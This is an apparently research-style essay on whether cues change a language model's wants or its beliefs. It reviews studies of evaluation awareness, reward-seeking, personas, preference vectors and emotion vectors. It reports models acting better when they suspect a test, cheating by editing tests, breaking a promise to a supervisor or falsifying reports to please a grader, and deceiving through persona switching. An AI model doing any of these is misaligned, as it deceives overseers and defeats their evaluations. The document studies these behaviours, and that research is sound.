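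Supposing that the courier is perfectly incompetent makes the explanation only slightly more complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Reversing the sign of all the wants, and making the planner pursue the opposite of whatever it is given, adds very little to the program, so we can't use simplicity to decide whether the courier loves the bonus or hates it. The explanation with no wants is also about as short as any explanation can be, since it contains little more than the behaviour itself.

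They also argue that the sensible explanation is probably more complicated than these, because it has to specify every human bias in detail. This is a conjecture with informal support, and the results depend on using a reasonable programming language. But the reversal of signs is enough to show that we can't infer what an agent wants from simplicity alone.

False beliefs belong to the planner in this scheme, so any set of reversals can be explained by saying that the cues change the planner and not the wants, or the other way round. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people agree about each other's wants because they share assumptions about what behaviour is reasonable. Even the bet on the colleague's bonus needs such an assumption, since a courier who wanted to lose money would take the other side. The assumption is mild for couriers but more doubtful for an unfamiliar kind of mind,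 though we can check it by seeing whether the agent reliably gets simple things it appears to want.

### Broad beliefs and narrow beliefs

A belief can explain a common axis only if it bears on all the behaviours. The belief that it is a public holiday explains why the courier takes a job that depends on the customer being at home, but not why the courier bets on football or skips the brake check. For those, the clock would also have to make the courier think that the favourite will win and the brakes are sound. If a single variable predicts the whole effect matrix well, it would be quite a coincidence for several unrelated beliefs like these to have changed in fixed proportions under every cue.

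Some beliefs are very broad. A courier who feels lucky today will expect the customer to be at home, the favourite to win and the brakes to hold. A courier who thinks the dispatcher has stopped checking will break many different rules. A change of persona might also involve a broad belief about which character is speaking. A common axis is therefore evidence for one broad belief over several narrow ones, but not for a drive over a broad belief.

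A broad belief can be tested with behaviours that serve the same want but don't depend on the belief. If the courier breaks rules because they think nobody is checking, the clock should have no effect on whether they break rules that a machine enforces. It should also have no effect once they have seen the dispatcher checking. An appetite for the bonus should still show in any choice where the courier could get it.

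Repeated success can also help distinguish a change in a want from a change in belief, at least for wants that can be satisfied. A hungry rat that keeps finding food behind a door becomes less hungry but more confident that the door leads to food. If it visits the door less and less, it is probably because it is less hungry.

### A model's belief that it is being tested

For language models, the most important broad belief may be that somebody is testing them. Many different cues can suggest a test, such as an artificial dilemma, a maths problem in a familiar format, or the tag that had a small effect in Järviniemi and colleagues' experiments. The belief also affects many kinds of misconduct. If a model would lie, cheat or disable a monitor when it could get away with it, believing that an examiner is watching lowers *p* for all three, so its conduct would improve in each case without any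 change in what it wants.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for this belief inside six open-weight models. They used 16 pairs of prompts that matched in style and content, except that one version suggested a real user and the other an evaluator. The difference between the two versions' average activations gave a direction for each layer. They then checked whether the direction could distinguish real conversations from questions in MASK, a benchmark for honesty.

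In every model, the direction separated real conversations from MASK questions, at least at the best layer. Given a random one of each, it ranked them correctly more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Random directions did worse. Benchmark questions also differ from conversations in topic, style and length, which might account for some of the result, but the matched prompts make these differences less likely to be the whole explanation.

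The models rarely mentioned the possibility of a test. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 answers from each model and had GPT-5.4 score them from 0, for no sign of awareness, to 3, for adapting strategically to the test. At least 93.9% of each model's answers scored 0. The internal reading barely predicted which answers would mention a test. The correlation was at most 0.19 in absolute value, and for four of the six models the direction predicted no better than random directions.

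When the researchers steered four of the models towards the evaluation end, the models mentioned tests more often, and the average score rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points at the most effective settings. So the direction can affect what a model writes. But researchers who count how often a model mentions a test could badly underestimate how often it distinguishes tests from real use.

A model can distinguish the two without acting on the difference, and Heidari and colleagues didn't measure whether the models behaved better. Tim Hua and colleagues, who had created the 16 pairs of prompts, did study behaviour, and reported in 2025 that intervening on a model's activations could weaken the behaviour it showed only under evaluation and make it act more as it does in deployment. The belief explanation needs this kind of evidence, because the researchers targeted the suspected belief and measured what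 the model did.

How much the belief usually improves conduct is less clear. Heidari and colleagues also cite Deckenbach and colleagues (2026), who conclude that models score as safer when they know how evaluations are designed, and Knecht and colleagues (2026), who conclude that awareness of evaluation has a limited effect on behaviour. Both conclusions may be right, since knowing how tests are designed is more useful than merely suspecting a test. The belief could even make conduct worse, because a model that thinks a scenario is fictional may think nobody will get hurt.

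At least one outside evaluator has declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. If most of a model's good conduct depends on believing it is being tested, many cues that seem to make it more honest may only make it more likely to suspect a test.

A good experiment would use steering to strengthen and weaken the model's belief that it is being tested, while measuring many kinds of behaviour, including some that no examiner would care about. If steering towards "test" reduced lying and sabotage but didn't change the model's taste in poems, that would fit a belief about being watched. If its taste in poems changed too, the steering would probably be affecting something besides that belief.

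### Opposite beliefs in copies of one model

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) deliberately changed models' beliefs to find out what drives the models' behaviour. They studied *reward-seeking*, which they define as how far a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers, for example during training. If the courier starts cutting through the park after hearing that bonuses are now more common, the courier evidently wants the bonus. Similarly, if a model changes its behaviour when it comes to believe that the grader rewards different answers, it is evidently seeking the grader's reward.

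The simplest approach is to state the grader's preferences in the prompt, but a capable model may take this as a test. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected, a model wrote that it should side with users because graders will reward that. A model that cared only about pleasing graders could therefore seem to care about users.

The researchers used *synthetic document finetuning*, further training on invented memos, articles and papers that treat a claim as fact. They used about 4,600 documents for each claim. The documents described what people or graders prefer but never showed a model acting on those preferences, so the model had no examples of that behaviour to imitate.

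Most of the claims were about matters of taste in Python code, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. The researchers chose these because neither option is more correct than the other. But teaching a model a single claim didn't show which drive was behind its behaviour. Suppose a model learns that the grader likes double quotation marks and starts using them. This may come from a drive to please the grader, or from a drive to please users if the model has inferred that they like double quotation marks too.

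Højmark and colleagues observed this and call it *belief transfer*. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional EU law on coding style. The model concluded that the leadership must want it to follow the law. In these early experiments, behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described, so the researchers couldn't use this measure to tell what a model was trying to please.

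The solution was to teach two opposing claims at once. One copy of a model learns that the grader prefers style *f* while users prefer the alternative, and another copy learns the reverse. If *R* is how often a copy uses style *f*, the measure is

$$\Delta_f = \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader likes } f,\ \text{users don't}) - \operatorname{logit} R(\text{users like } f,\ \text{grader doesn't})$$

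where logit means log-odds. A positive result means that the model sides with the grader, and a negative one means that it sides with users. The model can no longer please both, so belief transfer is a much weaker explanation. Anything the documents do equally to both copies, such as making them think more about quotation marks, cancels out.

### Testing the method on known aims

To check the method, the researchers trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure pointed to the authority each version had been trained to please. For example, the version trained to please the grader used one style 81 percentage points more often when the grader preferred it and users didn't than when the preferences were reversed.

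The results were worse on three longer sets of tasks. The versions trained to please graders and the leadership still gave the right answer, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on average. Højmark and colleagues point out that the original model already favoured the grader and the version trained to please users had learned its aim least well. When asked directly, that version named users as its priority 82% of the time, while the other two named their own authority 99% and 94% of the time.

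That is a plausible explanation, and training did move the model towards users compared with the original. Still, it means a small positive or negative result for a single model isn't very informative. A change between two versions of the same model is more trustworthy.

A second check used models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. In gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points for one of the coding styles. In Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points, which fits Redwood's impression that the training had affected Kimi less. The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so the change looks broader than a habit of editing tests.

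### Broken promises

Højmark and colleagues then studied four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and had no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided with the grader more and more as training went on, though the increase was uneven and some tasks showed little sign of it. The balance between users, the leadership and EU law changed much less, although users probably gained somewhat on EU law.

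The researchers also tested honesty. One copy of each model learned that the grader rewards completing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and another copy learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only with a particular editing tool. To get the permissions it needed, it had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
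|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

At the late checkpoint, the odds of breaking the promise were almost 70 times as high in the copy that thought the grader rewarded completion. At the early checkpoint they were only about twice as high. A second task, in which a model has to falsify official reports to succeed, also showed a small difference early in training and a large one late.

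In the late result, a difference in belief clearly reversed the behaviour. Both copies began with the same weights and presumably the same wants, yet one usually broke its promise and the other usually kept it. Someone who saw only their behaviour might have thought that one had a strong drive to finish tasks and the other a strong drive to be honest.

### What the contrast leaves open

The documents did more than change beliefs about the grader. At the early checkpoint, both copies broke the promise much less often than the original model, even though one had learned that the grader rewards completion. At the late checkpoint, the copy with that belief stayed near the original rate, and the other fell far below it. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so many documents about honesty made promises more salient to all the copies.

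If this effect is equal in both copies, it doesn't bias the difference between them, but it does make each copy's rate hard to interpret on its own. The late copy may have stayed near the original rate because the original model already assumed that graders reward completion. Or the new belief may have raised the rate while the emphasis on honesty lowered it by a similar amount.

The problem of *w* and *p* also arises when comparing checkpoints. A model's behaviour will shift more if it cares more about the grader, but also if the documents changed its beliefs more. All four checkpoints answered direct questions about the documents accurately. But during coding tasks, the late checkpoint mentioned what it had learned more often, even in reasoning of similar length. Among the longest pieces of reasoning on ten sets of tasks, the share that mentioned it rose from roughly 1% to 11%.

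The researchers therefore repeated the analysis of coding style using only answers in which the model had recalled the preferences correctly. An increase in siding with the grader was still very likely (a probability of at least 99.7% against each of the other authorities). However, this restriction left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of those ten sets. A stronger desire to please the grader probably explains part of the increase, but some of it could come from beliefs that influenced the model's decisions more often.

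The method also doesn't show why a model acts to please its grader. It might value approval for its own sake, or seek approval to avoid being retrained and so protect some other goal. Either motive would produce the same gap as long as a grader is present. The evidence about training comes from a single run. Future models may also detect an implanted belief and hide their reaction to it.

Giving two copies of a model contrasting beliefs about a cue could also help explain why the cue changes behaviour. Researchers could train one copy on documents in which countdown clocks are common in safety tests, and the other on documents in which they appear only in real work. If a clock then improved the first copy's conduct much more than the second's, much of the clock's effect would depend on what the model believes clocks indicate. If the effect were the same in both copies, and both had clearly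 absorbed the documents, beliefs about testing would be a poor explanation, although the clock might still affect behaviour through some other belief.

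## Whether a persona direction is a drive or a belief

A persona direction may reflect a belief about who is speaking, which is a different kind of belief from one about the world the model acts in, such as what a grader rewards.

Suppose a novelist is halfway through a scene in which a courier has just turned up the music in the depot. The novelist might think that someone who does this is probably a thrill-seeker, and have the courier take the risky job. Or the novelist might have the courier remember that the depot plays music on public holidays, and take the risky job because they expect the customer to be at home. In the first version, the courier wants big wins more than the novelist had assumed, while in the second the courier has the same wants as before and a new belief.

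Similarly, when a language model writes a character's lines, it is easy to confuse the network's estimate of which character is speaking with the character's own beliefs about its situation, such as whether anyone is testing it.

A change in the network's estimate of who is speaking can change either the speaker's wants or its beliefs. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) discuss an experiment of each kind in *The Persona Selection Model*. Training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to state that the United States has 38 states. The network had apparently inferred that the speaker lives in the 19th century, which changes what the speaker believes but not obviously what it wants. Training a model to write insecure code led it to express a desire to harm humans, so the inferred speaker had different wants.

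If the agent is the character, a change in the network's estimate can amount to a change of drive, because it alters how much the character wants some kind of outcome and affects many behaviours at once. But the network's own wants, if it has any, need not have changed, so the same shift need not be a change of drive if the agent is the network.

However, a new estimate may replace one character with another, whereas hunger changes what the same rat wants. For example, if the depot sends a different courier whenever there is music, the music hasn't made any courier want big wins.

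An observer could tell these cases apart by counting how often the risky job and the bet happen on the same day. Suppose a cautious courier takes the risky job 10% of the time and bets on football 10% of the time, while a reckless one does each 90% of the time, and every courier makes the two choices independently. If either is equally likely to turn up on a music day, there will be risky jobs on half of those days, bets on half, and both on 41% (0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1²). A single courier with a moderate appetite for risk, who does each half the time, would do both on only 25%.

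An experimenter could write a language model's first answer for it. If the network assigns probability to both of these characters, choosing the risky job in that answer should raise the chance of a bet to 82%, and choosing the safe job should lower it to 18%. If the network instead represents one character with a moderate appetite for risk, the first answer should matter much less. The job and the bet should look quite different, because models also tend to stay consistent with their own earlier answers, which could produce the same effect.

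### Steering as a change of prior

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, worked out the belief reading in most detail. Let *c* be the hypothesis that the speaker has a certain persona, *c*′ the hypothesis that it doesn't, and *x* the prompt. Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)} = \log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c')}$$

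The first term on the right is the *prior*, which depends on how likely the persona was before the model read the prompt. The second is the evidence, which is positive if someone with that persona would be more likely than anyone else to have produced the prompt. Bigelow and colleagues argue that examples in a prompt add evidence. Steering changes the prior, they think, because it pushes the model by the same amount whatever the prompt contains. In their full model, the log-odds of an answer that fits the persona are

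$$b + am + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where *m* is the steering strength, *N* is the number of examples, and *b* is the starting point with neither. The numbers *a* and γ set the size of each effect, and α makes later examples count for less.

Suppose *b* is −4, so the model initially gives such answers 1.8% of the time, and γ is 1 and α is 0.5. Sixteen examples then raise the log-odds by 4, the square root of 16, to zero, and the model gives such answers half the time. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds cuts the number of examples needed to 4, and steering that subtracts 2 raises it to 36. A little steering can therefore greatly reduce the number of examples needed to change a model's answers.

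To test this, Bigelow and colleagues used 1,000 statements for each of five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and a belief that life has no meaning. They asked the model whether it would say each statement. The answer that fitted the persona was "yes" for half the statements and "no" for the other half, so a general habit of agreeing wouldn't look like a change of persona. Before each question, the model saw up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant had answered as the persona would.

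The main results come from Llama-3.1-8B, and the researchers also tested Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They used the equation to predict the model's answers at steering strengths they had left out when fitting it. The predictions correlated at 0.98 with the actual probabilities, averaged over the five personas. The equation also predicted how many examples the model needed before it was more likely than not to give answers that matched the persona (*r* = 0.97).

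These are impressive fits for four adjustable numbers, but very strong steering broke the pattern, steering typically worked at only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect on some models, such as Phi-4-mini.

### A drive with the same equation

Suppose instead that each example raises the model's appetite for giving psychopathic answers, with later examples raising it less as the model gets used to them. Suppose also that steering raises the same appetite, and that the log-odds of a psychopathic answer equal the appetite plus a constant. This gives the same equation, except that *b* now represents a resting level of appetite instead of a prior. The correlation of 0.98 is therefore good evidence that the effects of examples and steering add up in log-odds, but no evidence that they change a belief rather than an appetite.

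The equation's discount on later examples fits the drive account slightly more naturally. By Bayes' rule, each independent example should add the same amount to the log-odds, but Bigelow and colleagues discounted later examples because previous studies had found that models respond this way. When α is 0.5 and γ is 1, the first example adds 1 to the log-odds and the hundredth adds only 0.05. A model that gives later examples less weight because they repeat earlier ones would behave like this, but so would an animal getting used to a stimulus.

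Some signals that accumulate in animal brains could serve as either a drive or a belief. Anderson and Adolphs (2014), in *A Framework for Studying Emotions Across Phylogeny*, point out that when an animal's brain adds up sensory input over time, the total might inform a decision, raise the animal's arousal or drive, or do both. Adolphs (2026), in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, gives the example of a mouse under a hawk's shadow. As the shadow grows, activity builds up in one part of the mouse's brain, and another part uses this signal to determine whether the mouse freezes or runs. It would be hard to tell from the signal alone whether it reflects growing evidence of a hawk or growing fear.

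The two accounts make different predictions about examples that carry no evidence. If the persona direction is a belief about the speaker, fifty answers that a psychopath and a kind person would be equally likely to give should leave it unchanged, while answers that only a kind person would give should reverse it. Every example in these experiments fitted the persona, so the evidence always grew with the number of examples.

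Beliefs also differ from drives in that an innocent explanation should weaken the evidence for them. Marks and colleagues describe *inoculation prompting*, in which developers train a model on the same insecure code but change the prompts so that the user explicitly asks for it. The model then doesn't become broadly misaligned. This result makes sense if the code is evidence about the speaker, since a helpful assistant would also write insecure code on request. The result would be odd if writing bad code simply strengthened an appetite for harm. I think this is the best evidence for the belief reading, though it comes from training rather than from cues in a prompt. Drives can also depend on interpretation, as when a shove from a friend makes most people less angry than the same shove from a stranger.

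Even if further tests favoured Bigelow and colleagues' account, the belief in question would be the network's belief about who is speaking. Their equation contains nothing about what the psychopath believes. So the network could be updating its belief as they describe while the character it writes comes to want new things.

### Whose wants they are

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic defend a broader version of this idea. According to their *persona selection model*, a network learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. Marks and colleagues are wary of attributing beliefs or goals to the network itself, but think it sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as readers do with characters in a story.

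One of their examples shows how a single cue could give such a character an apparent drive. Researchers asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other AI assistants and wrote the start of its reasoning, ending with the words "my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips". Its training probably didn't reward an interest in paperclips, but making them is a standard goal for dangerous AIs in stories. The model seems to have predicted what an AI's secret goal would be.

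Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant's character explains, and they set out several rival views. On the *operating system* view, the network is a neutral simulator and only the characters want anything. On the *shoggoth* view, at the other extreme, the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only to serve them. On the *actor* view, another human-like character plays the Assistant and may distort the part. On the *narrative* view, the network simulates a whole story, so the Assistant might turn bad because the plot is heading that way, without having planned to.

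The *router* view lies between the first two, and is particularly relevant here because it allows a drive that doesn't belong to any character. Suppose training rewards a model for keeping users engaged. The network might learn a simple mechanism that drops any character who bores the user and tries another. The system would pursue engagement even if none of its characters cared about it. Many cues could push its behaviour towards whatever holds the user's attention, and studying any one persona would not reveal the drive.

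Deception could arise in the same way. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If training rewards the model for denying that it knows about the 2024 Olympics, the network could make Alice lie, or it could switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. In the second case, the system misleads the user although neither character is dishonest.

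Evidence from inside models fits more than one of these views. Danilov and colleagues found that an early feature linked to the model's identity as an AI was active in 47% to 98.9% of samples while Gemma played their four characters. This might mean that the Assistant is playing the character, as on the actor view, or the network might just be tracking that somebody has asked an AI to play a part, which doesn't require the Assistant's wants to influence the performance.

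The Assistant's preferences sometimes appear where the Assistant isn't speaking. In another experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, a user promised to flip a coin, then set a dice puzzle if it landed heads or ask for a program to help poison a city's water if it landed tails. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete the user's message, and it continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variations of the test, it gave a higher probability to the outcome that led to the preferred task, while the version with only pretraining mostly stayed near 50%.

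On the shoggoth view, this could be because the network has taken on the Assistant's preferences as its own. On the operating system view, the Assistant's traits may simply leak into other characters. On the narrative view, the network may have learned to expect stories that go the way the Assistant would like. Marks and colleagues don't think the result favours any of these explanations much.

This does make it harder to use bets to separate beliefs from wants. A bet measures *p* only if wanting an outcome doesn't make the agent think it more likely. Someone who had Claude bet on this coin might conclude that Claude believed the coin was loaded.

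### A direction for preference

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for preferences inside two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They had each model repeatedly choose which of two tasks to carry out, from a pool of 6,000 that included maths problems, ordinary requests and harmful ones. From these choices they calculated how much each model valued each task. They then found a direction, which they call a *preference vector*, along which the model's activations predicted these scores.

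The direction's predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen for tasks the researchers had not used to find it. For topics they had left out entirely, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87. A separate model that encodes only the meaning of a text predicted the scores less well in both cases.

Steering with this vector also controlled Gemma's choices. The researchers added it while the model processed the words of one task and subtracted it for the other. The probability that Gemma chose a given task was about 1% when they steered against it and about 99% when they steered towards it, whereas a random direction of the same size had no effect. They settled the final range of strengths after looking at the results, but an effect this large hardly depends on that. The same methods produced no comparable effect in Qwen.

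Gilg and colleagues tested Gemma as its usual Assistant and as an evil persona, a man named Damien Kross who enjoys cruelty. They paired 500 harmful tasks with harmless ones on the same subjects, wrote an answer to each that did what the user asked, and used the preference vector to score the end of each answer. Harmful tasks scored 4.52 points lower than harmless ones for the Assistant, but 1.15 points higher for the evil persona.

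The wording of the prompts doesn't easily explain this change. With the same conversations, the text-encoding model's gap narrowed from −3.23 to −1.01 but didn't change sign. A persona called Aura, which claims to have an inner life but isn't cruel, also left the sign unchanged in Gemma. So the prompt seems to have changed how good harmful tasks are from the speaker's point of view, as a change of wants should. But the clean reversal occurred only in Gemma at the end of the answer. In Gemma at the end of the user's request, and in Qwen at both points, the gap shrank without crossing zero.

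The preference vector is not itself a drive, because a drive makes an agent want a particular kind of outcome and the vector isn't tied to one. When Gilg and colleagues added it during open-ended conversations, the evil persona seemed to become more evil and a contrarian persona more contrarian, but the Assistant didn't become measurably more evil. Adding it to the words of one task is a bit like taping a $20 note to one of the courier's parcels, which makes that parcel more attractive without giving the courier an appetite for big wins.

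Hunger and thirst also influence a rat's choices by making something more attractive, but they are two separate drives. Adolphs makes a similar distinction about the brain's reward system, which he would call a broad motivational system rather than an emotion because it supports so many different behaviours. So if the clock, the music and the nickname all changed an agent's choices through a direction like this, that would not be evidence that they arouse the same drive, since any three influences on its preferences might work through that direction.

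The vector also doesn't separate wants from beliefs. Gilg and colleagues fitted it to choices, and the courier's choices depend on *w* × *p*, the worth of the bonus multiplied by the chance of getting it. The vector may track a similar product. An experimenter could check by keeping a task the same but telling the model that the result will probably be deleted before anyone sees it. If the vector's reading fell, a cue could change that reading by altering either what the model wants or what it expects.

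### Good statements and true statements

The preference vector also distinguishes true statements from false ones, even though Gilg and colleagues found it using choices between tasks. They tested it on simple factual claims that both models reliably judged correctly. True claims scored higher than false ones by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen.

That result doesn't show that the vector is a belief, because the Assistant presumably prefers saying true things, so a preference vector should also distinguish truth from falsehood. Evidence from Gemma supports the preference reading. The gap between true and false claims went from +1.9 to −1.84 when the prompt described a pathological liar. If the vector only registered truth, the gap should have stayed the same, since a liar still has to know which claims are true. This evidence is weaker than the reversal for harmful tasks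 because the text-encoding model's scores for true and false claims also changed sign when a prompt told it to lie.

A better test would use unwelcome truths such as "Your dog has died", which an assistant has little reason to enjoy saying. If these scored as high as cheerful truths, the vector would be tracking truth or agreement more than value.

A persona direction may also be both a drive and a belief. Adolphs describes what philosophers call a *pushmi-pullyou* representation, which represents both how things are and what to do about it. An animal's alarm at a predator might be one, since it registers the danger and motivates escape. If persona directions are like this, the question of whether they are drives or beliefs may have no general answer. Researchers could still ask which part a given cue changes.

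### What different personas share

Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma six personas besides the Assistant, including a mathematician, a slacker and an evil persona called Damien Kross. The evil persona's preferences correlated at −0.15 with the Assistant's. But when the researchers applied the Assistant's preference vector to activations produced by the evil persona, its predictions correlated at +0.24 with the evil persona's preferences. This correlation is weak, but a vector that only tracked what the Assistant likes should have given a negative one. The results were similar for all 42 combinations of one persona's vector with another persona's preferences.

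The Assistant's vector also steered every persona. On average, it moved the probability of choosing the favoured task from about 5% to 95%, and it made the evil persona choose harmless tasks. This counts against the idea that the vector only makes the model follow its persona prompt more closely.

The personas therefore share some of the machinery for representing preferences. If a single agent were behind every persona, its own preferences might also show up whichever persona was speaking. Gilg and colleagues looked for this in the errors that one persona's vector made in predicting another's preferences. The errors leaned towards the preferences of the persona that the vector came from, with an average correlation of 0.67, and much less towards the Assistant's (0.29). After they controlled for the preferences of both personas in each pair, the Assistant's preferences explained the remaining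 errors slightly less well than the mathematician's did.

They found no preference common to all the personas. This is some evidence against the shoggoth view, and against an actor whose own wants influence every persona it plays. It can't rule out a hidden agent that doesn't care about maths problems or storytelling, because such an agent wouldn't affect choices between these tasks.

Personas created by training may share less. When Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen to be a sadist, the Assistant's vector predicted the sadist's preferences at −0.10, and the sadist's vector predicted the Assistant's at 0.05. But in a smaller Llama model, the original model's vector carried over to 11 characters that other researchers had trained. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a larger model may have room to represent different characters' preferences separately, but the two experiments differ in too many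 ways to tell whether model size explains the different results.

### Emotion vectors

A state such as desperation looks more like a drive than a general preference vector does, because it should favour particular kinds of action. Sofroniew and colleagues extracted emotion directions from Claude Sonnet 4.5 that are specific in this way and are active in a wide range of contexts. A message about an eviction notice activated the "desperate" vector, and one about a break-in activated "afraid", although neither message named the emotion.

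The vectors also respond to meaning, not just to emotional words. In one test, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. Changing the dose from 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg increased the activity of the "terrified" vector in the model's later layers, even while the model was still processing the user's cheerful message. At that point the vector seems to represent the danger, which is closer to a belief than to a want.

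But the vectors affect choices too. Adding the "blissful" direction raised the model's liking for activities, and adding the "hostile" direction lowered it. The researchers also tried 33 other directions. The emotions that were most active for activities the model already liked generally increased its liking for an activity when added (*r* = 0.85). Sofroniew and colleagues also report that emotion vectors influence how often Claude cheats on tasks, uses blackmail or flatters users.

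Many contexts therefore affect these vectors, and the vectors affect several kinds of misconduct. The argument for a drive depends on this pattern, but here it involves many vectors rather than one. The 171 emotions vary most along a dimension from fear to joy, which accounts for 26% of their differences. The next dimension, roughly the emotion's intensity, accounts for 15%. Two cues that both increase cheating might do so through different emotions.

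### The marks of an internal state

Anderson and Adolphs proposed features that distinguish an internal emotional state from a reflex. They wanted criteria that would apply to flies as well as people, without having to decide whether flies feel anything.

| Mark | Example in animals | Emotion vectors in Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Scalability: the state comes in degrees | A horse may glance at a strange object or leap away from it | "Terrified" is more active for a more dangerous dose |
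| Valence: the state is positive or negative | Approach and withdrawal | The main dimension correlates at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant emotions are |
| Persistence: the state outlasts its cause | Flies stay unusually active after repeated puffs of air | Mostly absent |
| Generalisation: many causes, many effects, and influence on unrelated situations | Bees that an experimenter has shaken respond pessimistically to an ambiguous smell | Many contexts activate the vectors, which affect preferences and misconduct |

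The clear difficulty is persistence. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the current words. On prompts where the user's emotion should differ from the Assistant's, readings at the end of the user's message correlated at only 0.11 with readings just before the reply. The readings just before the reply predicted the emotion in its first 20 tokens (*r* = 0.87), but the researchers found no lasting activity that tracked how the Assistant felt.

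Some emotional information does last. When a user wrote that a marriage had been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, the model's later-layer activations still differed between the two versions as it processed an identical sentence about an anniversary party. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) reports that in two small models, a classifier could still partly recover the user's original emotion hundreds of tokens into the reply. Anger and fear lasted longest, while joy and surprise faded quickly. But the user's message is still in the context at that point, and a sympathetic reply will keep referring to it, whereas the flies stayed active after the air puffs had stopped.

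Language models can also make a state last in a different way. According to Adolphs, animal brains seem to use loops of neurons that keep one another active, or chemicals that act slowly. A language model can instead retrieve the activations it stored while processing earlier text. Similarly, a courier who forgets everything each minute but keeps a diary could behave angrily all afternoon because of an entry about a quarrel with the dispatcher, even though no anger persisted from one minute to the next.

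A test like the one on bees could show whether stored activations carry an emotion into unrelated decisions. The experimenter would give a model a distressing conversation, then a neutral task, then an ambiguous choice, and would block the model from attending to the distressing conversation just before the choice. If the model were still more pessimistic than after a calm conversation, something other than rereading the distressing one would have to explain the difference.

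Even a positive result wouldn't show that the state was a drive, because the marks are better evidence of a central state than of its kind. Beliefs can have nearly all of them too. The courier's belief that it is a public holiday can be more or less confident, last all day, arise from many cues and affect many choices. Of the four marks, only valence bears directly on the difference between wanting and believing. Adolphs also says hunger and thirst share some of these features without being emotions, since they aren't about anything in the surroundings.

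Adolphs compares language models to S.M., a patient whose amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, was destroyed on both sides. She could describe what causes fear and how frightened people behave, but she handled snakes and spiders without showing any fear. Adolphs thinks she had the concept of fear without the state, and that the same is true of language models.

That comparison may underestimate how much a concept can affect a language model's behaviour. S.M. understood fear but still picked up snakes, whereas adding an emotion vector changes what Claude chooses. If the network writes whatever a desperate assistant would do, then applying its concept of desperation to the Assistant can change the Assistant's behaviour in some of the ways that being desperate changes a person's.

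It is still unclear whether the resulting character wants different things or expects different things. An emotion vector that makes Claude cheat more often might make it value finishing the task more, or might make it think it is less likely to get caught. The tests that separate the courier's wants from the courier's beliefs would help distinguish these. While steering Claude with the vector, researchers could test what it wants by asking it to choose between finishing the task by permitted means and something else it values, with both outcomes certain. They could also test what it expects by asking it to bet on whether a different assistant that has just cheated will be caught.
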